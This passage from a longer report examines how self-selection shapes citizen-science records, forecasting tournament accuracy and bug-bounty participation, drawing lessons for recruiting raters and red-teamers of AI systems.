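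| iNaturalist | Record wild plants and animals | 56% | 69% |
| eBird | Record birds | 51% | Not reported |

Far fewer people take part at any one time than have accounts. In June 2021, 5.4% of the accounts were active, and the share ranged from under 1% on Zooniverse to 49% on eBird.

The gender estimates are also approximate. For SETI@home, estimating gender from usernames gave almost the same result as the researchers' own reading of a sample of profiles. But the username method puts women at 32% of Galaxy Zoo's participants, compared with less than 20% in the earlier Zooniverse data. The two estimates cover different periods and used different software, so it is unclear how much the volunteers had changed.

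Estimates of age differ even more. Strasser and colleagues put the median age on iNaturalist at 22, while the average across the published biodiversity projects was about 51. Both figures may be skewed by which volunteers reveal their age. The iNaturalist estimate relied partly on usernames that contain a birth year, such as "bob1972", which young people may be more likely to choose. The published figures often came from surveys, some of which excluded anyone under 18, and retired enthusiasts may have been especially willing to answer.

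### When an unrepresentative pool can be accurate

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers don't resemble the general public, but they can still classify galaxies correctly because a galaxy's shape doesn't depend on who looks at it. Several volunteers classify each image, so the others can outvote someone who makes a mistake. If many volunteers make the same mistake, astronomers can find it by classifying a sample themselves.

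Self-selection causes no bias here if the people who stay away would have given the same answers on average, regardless of how many volunteers are men. Who volunteers matters more if some groups are better at the task, but experts can measure that difference too. Forecasting tournaments are a more direct test of whether people are more accurate on questions they choose.

Representation matters much more when researchers want to learn about the participants. For example, Spiers and colleagues say that a project collecting health data might need a cross-section of the population to produce valid results.

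Preference rating includes both kinds of task. Raters who check a chatbot's arithmetic are much like Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, while those who decide whether it should discuss drug doses are more like participants in a health survey.

### Where people look for wildlife

On eBird and iNaturalist, volunteers choose where to look. Every record can be correct and the resulting map can still be misleading.

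*Uneven biodiversity sampling across redlined urban areas in the United States* (Ellis-Soto, Chapman and Locke) compared about 10 million bird records from 195 cities with 1930s maps on which a federal agency graded neighbourhoods from A to D by how safe it considered mortgage lending there. The residents' race affected the grades. This practice is known as redlining because the maps showed D areas in red. Areas once graded A had 1,289 bird records per square kilometre, compared with 570 in D areas. D areas still had fewer records after the researchers adjusted for vegetation, open space and population density.

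In *Replication of "Historical redlining is associated with increasing geographical disparities"*, Bulla and Mikula reanalysed the published version of this study. They found a major coding error in the data on changes over time and could not reproduce the claim that the disparity had grown by 35.6% in 20 years. Their own models confirmed that D areas had fewer records overall, though some cities showed the opposite pattern. The yearly gap was large in percentage terms but at most about 25 records per square kilometre, even in 2020.

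Such a gap can distort a map. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 40 species of bird, and each visit by a birdwatcher has a 10% chance of recording any given species. After 30 visits, the first neighbourhood would have about 38 species on record. After 10 visits, the second would have about 26. The map would make the first look much richer in species, although both have the same number and nobody has misidentified a bird.

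Neighbourhoods may also differ in their wildlife, so uneven recording may not explain the whole gap. In *Historic residential segregation impacts biodiversity data availability disparately*, Locke, Chapman and Ellis-Soto looked at nearly 59 million records of animals, plants and fungi. In their adjusted models, A areas had more records than D areas for every group of species. But their estimates of how many species lived in each area, including unrecorded ones, differed significantly only for birds. These estimates are less reliable for groups with few records, such as fungi.

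Uneven coverage can also create a false relationship between wildlife and wealth. In *Evaluating the use of semi-structured crowdsourced data to quantify inequitable access*, Grade, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined checklists from Boston and Phoenix on eBird, where people submit lists of birds after an outing. Census tracts with higher incomes and larger proportions of white residents had more checklists, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as green space. Each extra $10,000 in median household income was associated with roughly 6–7% more checklists.

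Suppose birdwatchers visit wealthy tracts whatever birds live there, but visit poor tracts only if they have unusually many species. In the resulting records, poor tracts would seem to have more wildlife on average, even if wealth and wildlife were unrelated across the city. Grade and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called collider bias, by simulating tracts whose income and biodiversity were unrelated. A clear negative relationship appeared after they removed tracts that were low in either.

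A species map can depend heavily on who chooses the sites. *Mapping species richness using opportunistic samples* compares two maps of the number of species of mosses and related plants on the forest floor in Limburg, Belgium, one based on volunteers' records and the other on experts' visits to randomised sites. The two maps differed strongly. The volunteers had favoured places near their homes and places of greater environmental value. Their choice of sites may not be the only reason for the difference, because they had not reported how much effort they put in.

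Professionals don't always cover an area evenly either. In *Revealing biases in insect observations*, academic records were more clustered than volunteers' records and left more of the study area unexplored. The experts in Limburg avoided this problem by following a randomised plan. Volunteers could do the same if they were willing to visit less appealing places.

### How statisticians correct the map

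To test methods for correcting uneven coverage, researchers need to know the right answer. In *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott (2024) chose heather because satellites can detect it across Britain. They combined satellite maps with botanical records to estimate which one-kilometre squares contained heather in 1987–1999 and in 2010–2019. They then tried to reproduce those estimates using only the squares where volunteers had recorded plants.

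One of their six methods was poststratification, which sorts the squares into groups and gives more weight to groups that volunteers visited too rarely. Boyd and colleagues used ten bands of elevation and split each according to whether the square contained any protected land, which made 20 groups. Each visited square received the weight

**squares of that type in Britain ÷ squares of that type that volunteers visited.**

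Elevation is useful for weighting because it affects both how easily people can reach a square and whether heather grows there. Weighting by a variable that affected only one would do little to remove the bias.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why the method can help without solving the problem:

| | Share of all squares | Share of visited squares | Heather in all squares | Heather in visited squares |
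|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upland | 40% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Lowland | 60% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Heather grows in 44% of all squares but only 34% of visited ones, because volunteers rarely go to the uplands. Weighting upland and lowland squares by their actual shares gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%, which reduces the error from ten percentage points to four. The remaining error arises because the volunteers who did go to the uplands preferred squares with heather, and weighting by elevation can't correct for that.

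Boyd and colleagues found much the same with the real data. Most of the six methods brought the estimates closer to the true figure, but the usual margins of error generally did not include it. A researcher without satellite maps could easily have been too confident in the corrected estimates.

Statisticians can also model where people choose to observe together with what they observe. *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data* (2026) corrects for where volunteers placed their weather stations across North Carolina, because the placement was statistically related to the temperatures recorded. Even if every thermometer is accurate, a simple average of the readings could give the wrong temperature for the state.

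Records of where people looked and found nothing are also useful. eBird users report details such as how long an outing lasted, and can submit a complete list of the birds they noticed. If a complete list omits a species, that is some evidence that the bird was absent. iNaturalist records have no such list, but *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* describes a model that uses an observer's records of other species as a sign that the observer was looking. Red-teaming organisers could similarly keep failed attempts, which would show the developer which subjects and languages people had tested.

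Correcting feedback on chatbots is harder in one respect. Boyd and colleagues had a complete list of Britain's squares, including those no volunteer had visited. A developer can compare the subjects red-teamers choose with the questions in its product's logs, but the logs don't include questions from people who have never used the chatbot, or who stopped because it did not understand their language.

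## Forecasting tournaments: choosing which questions to answer

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the chances of future events, such as a prime minister resigning by the end of the year. The organisers score the estimates once they know what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities on which topics. Participants can often choose their questions, much as citizen scientists choose their projects, so researchers can check whether people do better on the questions they choose.

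### The Brier score

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

2 × (probability given to yes − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives the prime minister an 80% chance of resigning. The score, where lower is better, is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 if the prime minister resigns and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 if not. If the forecaster believes the 80% figure, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Reporting either 100% or 60% instead would raise it to 0.40. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

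### Who joined the Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament between five university-based teams, each of which recruited its own forecasters. The Good Judgment Project won in the first two years. It recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Applicants needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests.

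The first year began with 2,246 participants. Those who met the entry requirements were mostly men (83%) and US citizens (76%). Their average age was 36, and 64% had some postgraduate training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters and found that they knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than the general population. These participants suited a team that wanted accurate forecasts, but they would have been a poor sample for measuring how well the public can predict world events.

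Participants who answered at least 25 questions received $150 at the end of the first year, regardless of their accuracy. That is at most $6 a question, and the project encouraged people to update their forecasts while a question was open, which was 102 days on average. Most people answered considerably more than 25 questions for no extra money, so interest in the subject or a place on the leaderboard probably mattered more to them than pay, at least after the 25th question.

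Later contests have recruited from other groups. Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge* describes one for students around the world, which ran on the public website GJ Open from August to December 2025. The questions ranged from economic indicators to literary prizes. One of the top three finishers, Naraya Papilaya, was studying biology at the University of Edinburgh, so students evidently didn't need a relevant degree to do well. But we can't tell from three winners how the students who entered differed from those who didn't, or whether students forecast better or worse than other groups.

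### Why raw scores mislead

When people choose their own questions, a good average score may only mean that they chose easy ones. Suppose Ana is a better forecaster than Ben on every kind of question, but answers mostly hard ones:

| | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Questions answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical forecaster | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Ana | 0.08 | 0.40 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.336 |
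| Ben | 0.12 | 0.60 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.216 |

Ben's average looks much better, although he does worse than a typical forecaster on both kinds of question. An organiser who gave more weight to people with good raw scores would favour the wrong person.

Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by standardising scores within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the formula:

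(forecaster's score − average score on that question) ÷ standard deviation of scores on that question.

If the standard deviation in the example is 0.04 for easy questions and 0.20 for hard ones, Ana gets −0.5 on both kinds and Ben gets +0.5, which puts them in the right order.

However, standardising compares people only with others who answered the same question. If only specialists choose a question about North Korean missiles, an average specialist will get a standardised score of zero despite being much better on the subject than most participants.

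Item response models, which psychologists developed for educational tests, can reduce this problem by estimating each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. The specialists' results on other questions then help show how strong the competition was. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* applies this approach to forecasts.

### What question choice reveals about ability

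A forecaster's choice of questions can also be useful evidence about the forecaster. Ordinary scoring systems ignore skipped questions. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended a statistical model of forecasting ability to include which questions each person answered or skipped, alongside the probabilities they reported.

Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and modeling how many questions each person chose could give more information about their ability than the forecasts alone.

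Suppose half of all forecasters are strong and answer 60% of the questions they see, while the other half are weak and answer 40%. A new forecaster answers eight of the first ten questions they see. If each choice is independent, a strong forecaster is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁸ × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 11.4 times as likely as a weak one to do this. The chance that the new forecaster is strong rises from 50% to 92% before any question has closed. The evidence would be weaker in a real tournament because choices are not fully independent. For example, someone with a free evening may answer ten questions in a row.

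Merkle and colleagues' main finding is about how many questions people choose, so it doesn't show that people pick the subjects they know best. Good forecasters may answer more questions just because they enjoy forecasting and spend more time on it. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could also give people a new incentive to participate. But if forecasters knew that answering more questions improved their rating, weak ones could answer more too, and the number of questions answered would become a less reliable sign of skill.

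### Choosing trivia questions

To find out whether choice makes a group more accurate, researchers have to compare people who choose their questions with people who can't. *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, a dissertation by Bennett (2020), reports two such experiments, which Bennett first published with three colleagues in 2018. The experiments concern the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of a group's combined answer to be more accurate than a typical member's.

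The classic example is Francis Galton's report on a contest at an English agricultural exhibition, where nearly 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was within 1% of the right answer. Bennett points out that each of them had paid sixpence to enter. The fee may have deterred visitors who knew nothing about cattle.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 166 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them either 100 fairly easy general-knowledge questions or 100 harder ones, each with two possible answers. Everyone rated the difficulty of all 100 questions. Some participants then chose 25 to answer, five from each block of 20, while the others answered 25 that the software picked at random. The second experiment repeated the easy version with 118 new people and added a group who could answer as many questions as they liked.

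| Group | Average person's accuracy | Average share of correct answers per question | Questions the majority got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, assigned | 67.3% | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Easy questions, chose 25 | 86.1% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions, assigned | 48.6% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Hard questions, chose 25 | 53.9% | 56.9% | 58.5% |
| Second experiment, assigned | 69.2% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
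| Second experiment, chose 25 | 83.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| Second experiment, chose any number | 82.8% | 76.1% | 82.0% |

In the first experiment, people who chose from the easy set were individually 19 percentage points more accurate than people who couldn't choose. Part of that gain came from picking questions that were easy for everyone, which is the same problem as with raw Brier scores. The third column weights every question equally, however popular it was, which reduces the gain to 12 points. In the second experiment, equal weighting reduces the gain from 15 points to 5 for people who chose 25 questions.

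The remaining evidence suggests that people know something about their own expertise. When participants in the first experiment rated an easy-set question as easier than other participants did, they chose it 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Letting people choose which questions to answer, and how many, clearly raised the average share of correct answers, but the accuracy of the majority answer differed too little to show a benefit. The majority measure is less sensitive because a question that 80% of people get right counts the same as one that 55% get right. On the hard questions, it is unclear whether choosing made individuals more accurate.

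In both experiments, seven of the easy questions also went unanswered when people had to choose exactly 25. This didn't happen when people could answer any number, perhaps because they answered 44 on average.

### Choosing forecasting questions

Two later experiments found no such benefit for forecasts. In *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (2021), Widmer, Summerville and colleagues recruited novices on Mechanical Turk and gave them questions about economics, politics and conflict, such as the price of gold on a date a few weeks away. Participants received $8, and the most accurate 10% shared another $500.

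In the first experiment, 307 people ranked 25 questions by how much they wanted to forecast them. The researchers told some that they would get their three favourites and others that they would get three at random, but everyone got their favourites. The two groups had almost the same Brier scores and gave almost the same ratings of their motivation, enjoyment and prior knowledge.

This experiment tested whether people forecast better when they believe they have a choice of questions. Everyone answered the questions they preferred, so it could not show whether those were the questions they were best at. The researchers acknowledge that both groups might have done worse on questions they didn't want.

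The second experiment fixed this by randomly giving 270 people a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 questions and asking each person for three forecasts. People with a menu of three had no choice of questions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the menus, and it did not rise or fall steadily with their size.

People who chose from 10, 15 or 25 questions reported more prior knowledge of their subjects than people who had no choice. They seem to have used the choice to find subjects they felt they knew, but this did not improve their forecasts.

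The researchers say the experiments could detect medium-sized differences but might have missed smaller ones. Each person made only three forecasts, and a single surprising event can greatly change an average of three. The researchers also report no adjustment for question difficulty. If people with large menus chose harder questions, that could have hidden a real advantage.

### Do people know what they know?

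The most likely explanation for the different results is that people judge their own knowledge better in a quiz than in a forecast. Someone asked to name the largest continent can tell at once whether an answer comes to mind. A forecaster asked for next month's gold price has no answer to recall. Forecasters have to guess which subjects they will be good at researching and predicting, and knowing a lot about a subject may not make it more predictable. Widmer and colleagues mention their unpublished study in which participants could not tell their accurate forecast updates from their inaccurate ones.

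Overconfidence is common among more experienced people too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". It notes that forecasts by the Good Judgment Project's volunteers also tended to be overconfident.

Overconfident people can still choose questions well. Suppose someone feels 95% sure of their answers about cricket and gets 80% right, and feels 80% sure about opera and gets 60% right. They are overconfident about both, but they will still do better if they choose cricket. Bennett argues that choice should help as long as people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On this view, choice would stop helping if people felt equally sure of their good and bad answers. This may have happened on Gao and colleagues' platform, where contributors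 kept choosing tasks they did badly.

Bennett also tested whether some people are better at this than others by mixing six questions with no correct answer into a quiz that allowed people to skip. In one experiment, 20 of the 35 participants answered at least five of the six. The other 15 averaged 80.1% accuracy on the real questions, compared with 73.2% for the whole group. But people who skipped the impossible questions also tended to skip more of the real ones, so general caution may explain some of the difference.

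An organiser could use such questions to decide who should choose freely. Widmer and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the questions that people in tournaments prefer with the ones they answer well. Forecasters who choose well could then have more freedom, while organisers would give the others questions that suit them.

### Popular questions and neglected ones

Even if people choose well, a tournament needs forecasts on every question. Bennett worked on a team in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human and algorithmic forecasts. Each week, about 600 Mechanical Turk workers made five forecasts each, two of which had to be on questions new to them.

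For the first seven weeks, forecasters could choose any open question. By then, 54% of their forecasts were on a quarter of the 111 questions, while many questions had as few as five forecasters after a week. Much of the work on popular questions added little accuracy. Bennett simulated a limit of 75 forecasts per question on the 18 questions that had already closed. This removed about half of the forecasts but raised the crowd's average Brier score (lower is better) only from 0.378 to 0.381.

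From the eighth week, workers looking for a new question could choose only from the ten with the fewest forecasters. The table compares the team's combined human forecasts with those of a separate group run by IARPA:

| Period | Questions | Team's Brier score | IARPA group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 94 | 0.389 | 0.349 |
| Choice of the ten least popular | 295 | 0.319 | 0.345 |

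The team went from being less accurate than the IARPA group to being more accurate, but the statistical test was inconclusive about whether the change was real. The researchers also didn't assign the rule at random, so any improvement could have had other causes. For example, the team gave more weight to forecasters with a good record, and it knew more about their records later in the competition. Still, the result gives no sign that restricting choice did serious harm.

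Feedback on AI systems can have the same gaps. If raters can choose their prompts, a developer may get hundreds of judgements about recipes and only five about inheritance law. Offering the least-rated prompts first would spread the ratings more evenly, although raters who know nothing about inheritance law might then have to judge answers about it.

### When there is no outcome to score

All these experiments depended on having right answers. An organiser can even use outcomes to recognise a valuable dissenter. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a crowd in which 19 people make the same forecast and one makes a very different one. Once the outcome is known, the organiser can calculate how much the crowd's accuracy would change without each person, and may find that the dissenter had useful information the others lacked.

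A question of values, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to give a drug dose, has no outcome to score answers against. A developer therefore can't use accuracy to tell whether raters who chose that question were better judges of it than those who skipped it.

Proxy scoring lets researchers score forecasts on questions that won't close for years, but it doesn't solve this problem. It replaces the outcome in the Brier formula with the crowd's average forecast. If the crowd says 70% and one person says 30%, that person's score is 2 × (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.32, while someone who agrees with the crowd scores 0. This can identify good forecasters because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, and researchers can test that assumption on questions that have closed.

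For a value judgement, the same formula would measure only how closely a rater agrees with the other raters, so it would have the same drawback as the agreement tests for paid raters. In the earlier example, where 55% of the pool preferred the direct answer, a cautious rater who gave refusal a 70% chance of being the better response would get a worse proxy score than an enthusiast who gave it 35%. If the developer gave more weight to raters with good scores, enthusiasts would have more influence than their numbers alone gave them.

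## Bug bounties: how scope and pay change who reports

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find faults in an organisation's software, usually vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit. Some companies run their own programmes, and others use platforms such as HackerOne that list many programmes. Hunters, the people who search for these faults, choose where to look and how long to spend. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a fault, so a hunter can find a real fault and earn nothing for it.

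Each programme publishes its scope, which lists the products people may test and the kinds of fault it accepts. Many also choose who may take part. Sridhar and Ng (2021) report in *Hacking for good* that 79% of programmes on the HackerOne platform, where one of them worked, were private at the last count, so hunters needed an invitation. Public programmes attracted 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones on average, but about ten times as many invalid reports.

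### How hunters choose a programme

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list what affected their decisions. They then had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

To rank the factors, they used a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to turn raters' preferences into scores. It gives each factor a "worth", and the chance that a hunter considers one factor more important than another is

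worth of the first ÷ (worth of the first + worth of the second).

| When choosing a programme | Worth | As a benefit of bug hunting | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.156 | Money | 0.191 |
| Expected reward | 0.120 | Learning | 0.170 |
| Table of rewards | 0.117 | Enjoyment | 0.140 |
| Familiar technology | 0.113 | Protection from legal action | 0.118 |
| Age of the programme | 0.023 | Reputation | 0.048 |

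Scope ranked first among the reasons for choosing a programme, slightly ahead of pay. The formula gives a 57% chance that a hunter rates scope above the expected reward, and an 87% chance that they rate it above the programme's age. Pay appears twice in the first list, so its ranking there may understate how much it matters.

Most of the hunters interviewed preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to find a bug. Most also preferred technology they already knew. A programme's scope therefore affects which skills it attracts, since someone who tests only websites has little reason to join a programme that covers only a phone app. Scope can also affect what people report. Two hunters said they might keep quiet about a possible bug to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope.

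Higher pay doesn't attract everyone. One hunter sometimes looked for programmes that paid nothing, because it was easier to find vulnerabilities there.

Reputation came second to last among the benefits, although earlier researchers had thought it might matter as much as money. The sample may partly explain this. Most of the 159 hunters probably came from a group of 586 whom Akgul and colleagues contacted because they already had a public bug report. Nine interviewees said that programmes don't take hunters without a reputation seriously, and five said that a good reputation leads to private invitations. People who gave up because they couldn't get started might have rated reputation higher, but the survey was unlikely to reach them.

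### Why hunters move to new programmes

Hunters often leave a programme when a new one opens. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) covers 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme would receive about 40% as many valid reports in its fortieth week as in its fourth.

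To see why hunters move, Maillart and colleagues estimated a hunter's expected payoff from continuing to search:

expected payoff = chance of finding a kth bug × total reward for k bugs.

Within one programme, a hunter's chance of finding a k-th bug fell roughly as k^−1.85 while the total reward grew as k^1.40, so the expected payoff (the chance times the total reward) fell as k^−0.45. Across all the programmes a hunter worked on, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. At the tenth bug, it would be about 35% of its starting level for a hunter who stayed in one programme and about 155% for one who moved between several. These figures don't account for the hunter's time.

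Maillart and colleagues think that each hunter brings a particular set of skills and soon finds most of the bugs those skills can reveal. If so, a programme needs different people more than extra effort from the same ones. In their data, a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs. This is only a correlation, and software with many easy bugs may attract more hunters.

It is less clear how much new programmes harm old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that an existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for each new programme launched that month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger set of HackerOne data. They point out that organisations may join because existing programmes are doing well, which would distort a simple comparison. To reduce this distortion, they used the number of recent data breaches to predict how many organisations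 would join.

Both results may be right, because the programmes differed. All the programmes in Sridhar and Ng's data had started as private, and private programmes may have a more stable group of hunters. The platform had also grown, so a single launch may have made less difference.

### Google's 2024 reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most important products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important ones stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who all had positions at Google, used the company's internal records to study what happened next.

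Wang and colleagues analyzed the reward increase as an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a known date. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 hunters reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They excluded later reports because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and many more hunters began to use AI tools. They also excluded bugs from special events and grants, which often involved top hunters.

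The comparison programmes were two others run by Google, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. Neither changed its posted rewards during the study.

| | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | +11% |

The main programme received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues say there is no definitive evidence that the higher rewards caused it. After allowing for existing trends, they estimated a jump of about ten bugs a month in July 2024, with a margin of error from eight fewer to 28 more.

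Publicity could also have contributed to the increase. In October 2024, Google moved its Cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards. The analysis counts both programmes together, but the announcement may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared. This check is also imperfect, because a large grant in December drew some of the best hunters away from the remaining programme.

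The evidence is stronger for valuable bugs. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good, or "high merit", rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Bugs in "Tier 0", the most important products, rose by three a month. Neither rose significantly in the comparison programmes, and both increases remained when the Cloud bugs were excluded. Tier 0 bugs also jumped significantly in July 2024 itself, which Wang and colleagues consider their closest evidence of a causal effect.

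However, Tier 0 bugs were rare. The published figures imply about six in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. Google's reward table also had no column called Tier 0 before July 2024, so a change in how reviewers classified bugs could explain some of the increase, but not the rise in high-merit reports.

### Who found the extra bugs

Higher rewards did not increase the number of people submitting their first report each month, which stayed roughly constant through the end of 2024. But a small group of those who joined after rewards rose found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had moved from Google's other programmes.

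Veterans, who had submitted reports before the increase, also found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. They seem to have shifted to higher-paying targets. Among all hunters, the share of bugs in Google's ordinary products fell by about half.

Google would have missed these changes if it had only counted participants, because a few people can have a large effect on the results. In Anthropic's red-teaming, for example, about 50 workers made most of the attempts.

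Wang and colleagues suggest two kinds of bug hunter, incidental and professional. Incidental hunters come across a bug while using a product, and report it if the reward is worth the effort of writing it up. Doubling the reward doesn't make them come across more bugs. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties, so they have reason to compare programmes and choose the ones that pay best.

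This differs from the postal surveys, where a small payment mainly attracted people with little interest in the topic. Those surveys paid everyone the same few dollars for a task anyone could do. A $101,010 bounty is worth most to someone with a realistic chance of winning it.

The newcomers may have succeeded because more skilled people joined the programme, perhaps from other companies' bounties. The same kinds of people as before may also have joined but worked harder because the rewards were higher. Google had no data on newcomers' experience or their work elsewhere, so Wang and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

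### How pay can matter both a little and a lot

Economists measure how strongly people respond to pay with elasticity. Here it is

percentage change in the number of bugs ÷ percentage change in the reward.

An elasticity of 0.2 means a 10% higher reward goes with 2% more bugs. If the elasticity is above 1, the number of bugs rises by a larger percentage than the reward does.

Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how bug hunters respond to pay, using HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme received each month varied with its average bounty, controlling for factors such as the programme's age and how quickly it fixed bugs. In their main model, doubling the bounty was associated with about 0.5 more reports a month. The typical programme received four, so the elasticity was about 0.2. Their elasticity estimates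 ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, and they concluded that hunters are motivated largely by things other than money.

The overall figure at Google was almost the same, but it hid large differences between types of bug:

| Google's main programme | Change in bugs per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
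| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

The estimate for Tier 0 was 7.24, but with so few bugs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 32.4. The range for high-merit bugs, 0.36 to 5.39, includes values below 1.

Because most bugs are minor, the overall elasticity can be low even when reports of serious bugs respond strongly to rewards. Suppose a programme receives 95 minor bugs and five serious ones a month, with elasticities of 0.1 and 2. If it doubles its rewards, it will receive 104.5 minor bugs and 15 serious ones on average. The total rises by only 19.5%, so the overall elasticity is about 0.2, although the number of serious bugs has tripled.

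Sridhar and Ng could not separate serious bugs from minor ones, so they thought their estimate was probably too low. HackerOne's managers had also told them that new hunters cared little about bounty size and the best hunters cared more. The Google results fit that view.

The fit is imperfect, because the number of high- or critical-severity bugs reported responded to pay little more than the number of bugs overall. Severity describes how dangerous an attack is, while the tier describes which product it affects. Perhaps hunters find it easier to choose a better-paid product or write a better report than to find a more dangerous flaw.

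The elasticities also depend on average payments, which reflect what people found as well as what Google offered. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards had not changed. A few valuable discoveries can therefore make a programme look as if it has become more generous.

### When curl stopped paying

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, started a paid bug bounty in April 2019 and later removed the rewards altogether. Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions through early July were "AI slop" and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The project received about two submissions a week, so it received about one genuine report every ten weeks.

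AI had made plausible reports much easier to write. A 1% chance of a $500 reward is worth $5 on average, which would not justify a day's work but might justify two minutes with a chatbot. Anyone willing to submit reports without checking them could therefore benefit from a bounty, while the maintainers had to read them all.

Curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Reports soon became less frequent, although Stenberg's weekly summary of 12 February 2026 mentions that some slop had already reached the new inbox.

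By late February, the flood of reports to curl had "dried out substantially", Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again*. But curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub when it stopped paying. Stenberg thought the move might have caused some of the drop, since people sending slop might not have found the new address yet. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

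Reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that slop had stopped being a problem and that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026). At a 15% confirmation rate, that would be about one real vulnerability a week.

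The end of the bounty probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Stenberg gives most of the credit to better tools, in remarks quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had noticed the same trend, so a decision by curl alone can't explain it.

Curl's experience shows that a well-known project can receive many useful reports without paying for them. We can't tell whether different people were sending them, because someone who submitted nonsense in 2025 could have submitted a real vulnerability in 2026 by using a better model. We also can't tell how many more reports the project would have received if it had kept paying.

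The maintainers struggled to keep up with the good reports too. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, among the posts with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). From 26 October, they asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly, partly so that others could help assess them.

By then, AI had played some part in every recent report, Stenberg says in his post *"ignore the slop"*. A later post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an Anthropic service that scans open-source software. A curl maintainer signed the project up, and on 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. The maintainers had decided to take part and Anthropic had decided how to search, so these reports didn't depend on a bounty hunter choosing curl or weighing up the reward.

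### Bounties for AI models

Scope also matters in the bounties that AI companies now run. Wang and colleagues report that Google added AI products to its abuse programme in 2025. Those products accounted for most of the programme's additional high-merit bugs that year, although better AI tools may also have helped people find the bugs.

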